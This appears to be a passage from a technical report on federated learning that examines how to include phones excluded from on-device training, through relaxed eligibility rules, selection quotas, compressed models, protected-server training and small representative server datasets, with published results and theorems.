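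Other recent research offers little direct evidence about real excluded users. Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias in federated learning, published up to the end of 2024. Fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the field they were meant for, and most split standard datasets among simulated clients. Researchers could test the effect on excluded users by leaving some real phone models out of both ordinary and worst-group training, then comparing how well the two methods work on data from those phones' owners.

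Deng and colleagues' design suggests a partial remedy, because the clients that report losses don't have to be the ones that train. If the server combined losses by group, reports from phones with too little memory to train could increase the weight given to similar phones that do train. As with reweighting, this would help only if the owners of both kinds of phone typed in similar ways.

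## Bringing missing users into training

Weighting and worst-group training can only rebalance the data from participating phones. To learn from people whose phones never train, a company needs data from them or from people like them. It can change how it chooses phones, shrink the model so that more phones can train it, move the training off the phone, or collect a small dataset that represents all its users.

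### Relaxing one rule at a time

Relaxing one rule lets a phone train only if the phone sometimes meets all the other rules at once. In an earlier example, a phone charged at work on a mobile connection and lay idle and unplugged on home Wi-Fi every evening. If the company replaced the charging rule with a minimum battery level, this phone could train in the evening. But if another owner has no Wi-Fi and always uses the phone while it charges, relaxing just one rule would not be enough to let that phone train.

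The phone's owner usually pays for mobile data. Without the Wi-Fi rule, and assuming four bytes per parameter and no compression, the download and upload for each round could use about 11 megabytes of mobile data for a model with 1.4 million parameters, such as Gboard's early next-word model. A model with 10 million parameters could use 80 megabytes. A company could limit the expense by using each phone's mobile data for only one round a month.

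A looser rule can also increase participation among people who already train the model. In the two-group example, doubling the participation of both newer and older phones left the model unchanged, so the company needs to check which phones a change adds. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, Google's phones already report their device model, operating system and state when training began, without identifying the owner.

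No published experiment seems to have relaxed one rule on real phones and measured the effect on the model. Daly and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that phones that train in shared rounds aren't independent, which undermines an ordinary A/B test. If phones under the old and new rules competed for places in the same rounds, adding phones to one group would displace phones from the other. The company would have to train a separate model under each rule, then test both models on all kinds of users.

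### Quotas, waiting periods and return times

In stratified selection, the server divides the waiting phones into groups and reserves places for each group. Google's original server gave every waiting phone the same chance of being selected, though Bonawitz and colleagues noted that their design could also work with methods that correct selection bias.

Suppose a round needs 500 phones, and 1,000 of the 25,000 phones waiting are older models. Random selection would pick about 20 older phones. A 20% quota, set to match their share of users, would pick 100. Each older phone would then train in 10% of rounds instead of 2%, so its owner would bear more of the work.

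Quotas suit products with many more phones waiting than a round can use. In smaller populations, where the server needs every phone it can get, quotas waste phones and weights work better. With 2,400 newer phones and 100 older ones, for example, a quota of 20% older phones would limit a round to 500 phones. Keeping all 2,500 and giving each older phone six times the weight would also give older phones a 20% share, with the precision of 1,500 equally weighted phones.

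A quota also has to count updates received rather than phones selected. Otherwise, a server that selects extra phones and keeps only the first updates to arrive could still discard most of the older phones' work. The server would have to wait for enough updates from each group or use asynchronous training.

The evidence for quotas comes from simulations. In the study of mobile operator records, for example, giving each device tier an equal share of the training data reduced the disparity in errors by about a third. That study balanced three large pools of data, so it didn't test whether a server could fill its quotas from phones that are only sometimes available.

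A waiting period between contributions limits the phones that train most and leaves more places for other phones, but it doesn't help phones that never qualify for training. According to Daly and colleagues' 2026 paper, Google let each phone contribute to an English-language Gboard model at most once every 144 hours. Training took 85 days, so even a phone that qualified every night could contribute no more than 15 times. Google had to tune the waiting period carefully because each round needed thousands of phones and fewer are available at some times of day.

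The server suggests when each phone should reconnect, a method Google's engineers call pace steering. In large populations, the server randomizes these times and has phones connect only as often as the scheduled work requires. A phone reconnects at the suggested time only if it meets the eligibility rules then. Google designed pace steering to control server load and to bring enough phones together for secure aggregation, not to make the training population representative.

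A company could adapt pace steering by asking under-represented types of phone to return sooner. This would take little effort and could help phones that qualify but rarely get work. In the Japanese Gboard run, 20.5 million available phones never received any. But Google has not published a test of pace steering for this purpose.

### When selection favours speed

Many methods for choosing clients aim to finish training quickly. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, describe one called FedCS, which fits as many clients as it can into a fixed deadline. Another, Oort, gives each client a score for the usefulness of its data, based on how much data it has and how high the model's loss on it is. If the client's expected time, $t_i$, exceeds a target, $T$, Oort reduces the score:

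$$\text{score}_i = \text{usefulness}_i \times \left(\frac{T}{t_i}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a phone that takes three times the target time keeps only a ninth of its score, so its data must be nine times as useful to match a phone that meets the target. Oort can therefore pass over rare data because it is on a slow phone, even though the usefulness score favours data that the model handles badly.

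*A Systematic Literature Review on Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Smestad, 2023) covers 47 studies, only three of which treated fairness as their main challenge. It warns that always choosing the fastest devices keeps the others from taking part.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FedDance*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose when training favors convenient devices. They simulated 1,000 devices, with availability taken from the 2020 keyboard trace, and chose ten per round to train a speech recognition model. Choosing the most available devices first gave a final accuracy 12.5% lower than choosing at random, and that model began to get worse after about 800 of the 1,000 rounds.

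The test favored devices that were more available, rather than those with faster processors, but both preferences concentrate training on the devices that are easiest to train on. The researchers also deliberately gave the most available devices the most unbalanced data. Their result shows that such a preference can do serious harm, but not how much harm it does on real phones.

In another test, Chen and colleagues gave the most unbalanced data to the least available devices. Oort's final accuracy was 3.1% below that of random selection. REFL, the method from *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning*, was ahead for the first 300 rounds but finished 2.0% below random selection, although it favours the least available devices. Chen and colleagues suggest that these devices trained too rarely for the model to make full use of their unusual data. Behfar and Mortier had better results with a similar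 preference for less available devices, so its value probably depends on the data and on how strongly the server applies it. A company trying any of these methods should compare it with random selection.

### Smaller models for phones with little memory

Recommendation models often contain an embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each product, film or book. A table with 100 million products and 32 numbers for each would need 12.8 gigabytes, too much for most phones. A company training the model could exclude phones that can't hold the table, or shrink the table for everyone. *Heterogeneous Federated Collaborative Filtering Using FAIR* (Desai, Meisburger and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a method that gives each phone a version of the table that fits its memory.

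1. The server assigns every number in the table to a slot in a much shorter list. It uses a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters the numbers among the slots.
2. The server fills each slot with the average of the numbers assigned to it, and sends the list to the phone.
3. The phone uses the same hash function to find the slots for a product. It trains the values in the list on its owner's data and returns them.
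4. The server copies each slot's new value to all the table entries assigned to it, then averages the resulting tables from all the phones.

Phones with different amounts of memory need compatible lists. FAIR makes each list's length a power of two, so that each slot in a shorter list combines whole slots from a longer one. If one phone's list has four slots and another's has two, the first slot of the two-slot list combines slots 1 and 3 of the four-slot list, and the second combines slots 2 and 4. With lists a quarter of the full size, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.3% to 88.2% when the researchers used unrelated assignments instead.

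The researchers tested FAIR on book and shopping recommendations, using the 100 most active users in each dataset. The results table compares FAIR with training only on devices that could hold the model's full table. Under FAIR, the other devices used a version half the size. The scores measure how high the model ranked the items people had chosen, and 1 is perfect.

| Devices that can hold the full table | Books, those devices only | Books, FAIR | Shopping, those devices only | Shopping, FAIR |
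|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.037 | 0.271 | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| 20% | 0.247 | 0.258 | 0.006 | 0.109 |
| 30% | 0.238 | 0.270 | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| 50% | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.090 | 0.121 |

FAIR helped most when few devices could hold the full table. When half of them could, it made almost no difference for books. Compression also lowered quality. If every device could have trained the full table, the scores would have been 0.278 for books and 0.178 for shopping. FAIR came close to that score for books but fell much further short for shopping.

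Matching the model to each device didn't always beat shrinking it for everyone. When half the devices had a table a sixteenth of the full size and the rest had the full table, FAIR scored 0.276 for books, compared with 0.208 when every device had the small version. For shopping, it scored 0.056 with the mix of sizes and 0.060 with only the small version.

The researchers assigned memory without regard to people's tastes, so the gains came from more data rather than more representative data. FAIR could help more if owners of cheap phones want different products than other users do. It reduces memory use but not computation, so it does little for phones with slow processors, and it doesn't help people whose phones fail the charging or Wi-Fi rules.

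FAIR can shrink a table further than two earlier methods, HeteroFL and FedHM, but it isn't best for every kind of model. In a test on handwritten digits, with devices whose models were 2 to 64 times smaller than the full model, FedHM reached 98.4% accuracy and FAIR reached 96.4%.

Phones can train a small set of parameters added to a language model and leave the rest fixed. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this could let phones train somewhat larger models. They put the practical limit for phones at about 10 to 20 million parameters, and thought models with billions were too large to train on phones even with such methods.

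### Moving the training to a protected server

A phone that only uploads data doesn't need the memory or processing power to train a model, but it's hard to let a server use private text without letting the company read it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's hardware. Each environment can produce cryptographic proof of which program it is running, and the server's operator can't normally read its memory.

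1. The phone receives an encryption key and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process its data.
2. The phone checks that the key comes from approved software. In the current system, it also checks that the policy is in a public log, where outsiders can inspect it.
3. The phone encrypts its data and uploads them.
4. A protected key service releases the decryption key only to a program that the policy allows.
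5. That program trains the model inside the protected hardware and adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. The company receives only the resulting model.

Where training happens greatly affects who takes part. In the version of this system that Google first proposed for federated learning, phones still computed their own updates and the protected server combined them. Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this did not remove the bias caused by differences between clients, because phones still had to be online to contribute to each stage of training. In a March 2025 revision of their paper, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues explained how to compute the updates on the server as well.

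Google has now put this full version into production for Gboard, as Daly and colleagues reported in September 2026. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that Google had already built for usage statistics. Meta's Papaya also uses protected hardware, but only to combine updates, so phones still have to train the model.

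Once the server holds the uploads, it can choose a training schedule without waiting for phones to become available. For the English-language model, Google collected 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round. The server could use every upload once before repeating any, which takes about 1,800 rounds. The table compares the first 5,000 rounds under each system.

| | Training on phones | Training on a protected server |
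|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any one phone contributed to | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between a phone's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |

Participation was therefore nearly equal among phones that had uploaded data. This also let Google add less noise for the same level of privacy, because the model depended less on any one phone.

Other phones are still missing because the rules on Wi-Fi, charging and battery level still apply, and owners can still opt out. A phone also has to upload its data before training starts. Google allowed six days for collection for the Japanese model. A longer period would reach more of the phones that rarely qualify, but it would leave less time for training before the decryption keys expire. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes 20, only 10 days remain for training.

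The new design weakens the case for some of these rules. A typical Gboard phone had about 400 sentences. At 50 bytes each, that would be roughly 20 kilobytes, far less than a model update. Uploading that over a mobile connection would cost most people very little, and encrypting it uses little power. Google could test whether dropping the Wi-Fi or charging rule brings in different users, but the 2026 paper doesn't report such a test.

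Daly and colleagues report a live test of an English-language model, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The new model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed Gboard's suggestions. It trained in three weeks instead of two months and used a third of the privacy budget, a measure of how much the model could reveal about any one person. These benefits don't show that service improved for people whose phones had rarely taken part in training, because the paper doesn't break down the results by type of phone and the two models differed in more than who took part.

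Protected hardware also requires a different kind of trust. The guarantees from Eichner, Ramage and colleagues don't cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer data from patterns such as timing and memory use. Flaws in the processor could also expose data. Some people who accept training on their phones may refuse to upload what they type, even if it is encrypted, which would create a new difference between those who take part and those who don't.

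The largest models that Google had trained this way had 10 million parameters, no more than phones could already handle. Much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected system and faster communication between its machines.

### A small dataset for clients that never take part

Some people will never upload anything, so a company may need to collect data from a representative group by other means. In server-assisted federated learning, the server uses updates from clients and also trains on a small dataset of its own. In *Understanding Server-Assisted Federated Learning in the Presence of Incomplete Client Participation*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that such extra data can be necessary.

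Their first theorem covers tasks with two possible labels. Let $\omega$ be the fraction of clients that take part. For any learning method, there is some combination of data and missing clients for which a perfect model exists, but the method's error rate satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\text{error} > \frac{1-\omega}{8}\right] > \frac{1}{20}$$

If 90% of clients take part, the error can exceed 1.25% with a probability of more than 5%. This limit doesn't depend on how much data each participant has, because two rules might fit all the participants' data equally well but disagree about the missing clients, and more data from the participants can't show which rule is right. This worst case doesn't apply if all clients have the same kind of data or the server chooses clients at random.

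Their second theorem shows that the error can fall towards its minimum if the server has examples drawn from the whole population. Let $Q$ be the mixture of the participants' and the server's data, and $P$ the whole population. For any model $h$, let $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ and $\varepsilon_P(h)$ be how much worse it does than the best model for each. The theorem requires constants $a$ and $b$ such that, for every model,

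$$|\varepsilon_P(h) - \varepsilon_Q(h)| \le a\,[\varepsilon_Q(h)]^{b}$$

A model that is nearly the best for the mixture must therefore also be nearly the best for the population. The constant $a$ can be very large, although the researchers call this condition mild. If 20% of users never take part and the server's data make up 0.1% of the mixture, the missing users account for only 0.02% of it. A model that is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else has an excess error of 0.02% on the mixture and 20% on the population, so with $b = 1$, $a$ must be about 1,000. The guarantee may then be of little use until the company has an enormous amount of data.

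SAFARI, the researchers' training method, gives the server's small dataset more influence than its size would suggest. Each round is an ordinary FedAvg round with probability $r$. Otherwise, the server updates the model using only its own data. The choice of $r$ affects how much of the error this corrects. In the two-group example, suppose older phones never train, so client rounds pull the model towards 0 and server rounds pull it towards 2.0, the best value for all users. If every round moves the model a tenth of the way to that round's target, $r = 0.8$ leads to an average of 0.4, which corrects only a fifth of the error. Accordingly, the proof that SAFARI converges requires a smaller $r$ when clients' data differ more.

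The researchers tested SAFARI with ten simulated clients, up to four of which never took part. The table shows the hardest case for handwritten digits, in which each client had only one type of digit.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FedAvg, no clients excluded | 84.5% |
| FedAvg, two clients excluded | 71.6% |
| FedAvg, four clients excluded | 57.1% |
| SAFARI, four clients excluded, 50 server examples | 73.7% |
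| SAFARI, four clients excluded, 1,000 server examples | 88.1% |

Excluding four clients removed about four of the ten digits from training, so FedAvg could hardly have scored above 60%. When every client had all ten digits, excluding four clients reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Real users' data probably falls between these extremes.

The gain from 50 examples is large, but these results don't compare SAFARI with a model trained only on the server's data. A simple model can recognise digits fairly well after training on 1,000 examples, so the clients may have added little in the last row. In *Accelerating Hybrid Federated Learning Convergence under Partial Participation*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose also using the server's data to guide how clients train and how the server combines the clients' updates.

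The main practical problem is finding representative data. Yang, Qiu and colleagues argue that many companies already have a server dataset for designing and checking models. But this data can differ from what people do on their phones. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of using Wikipedia text in place of typed messages. Similarly, Google's snippets from consenting Gboard users contained far more web input than the text on phones did.

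A company could instead recruit people from the groups that its rules exclude and pay them to share some of their typing. It could also lend phones to people who don't own one. Recruiting small groups beyond their share of the population would help, since a random sample of 1,000 examples would include only about 50 from a group that produces 5% of the text. The company could then give the extra examples less weight to restore the right mix.
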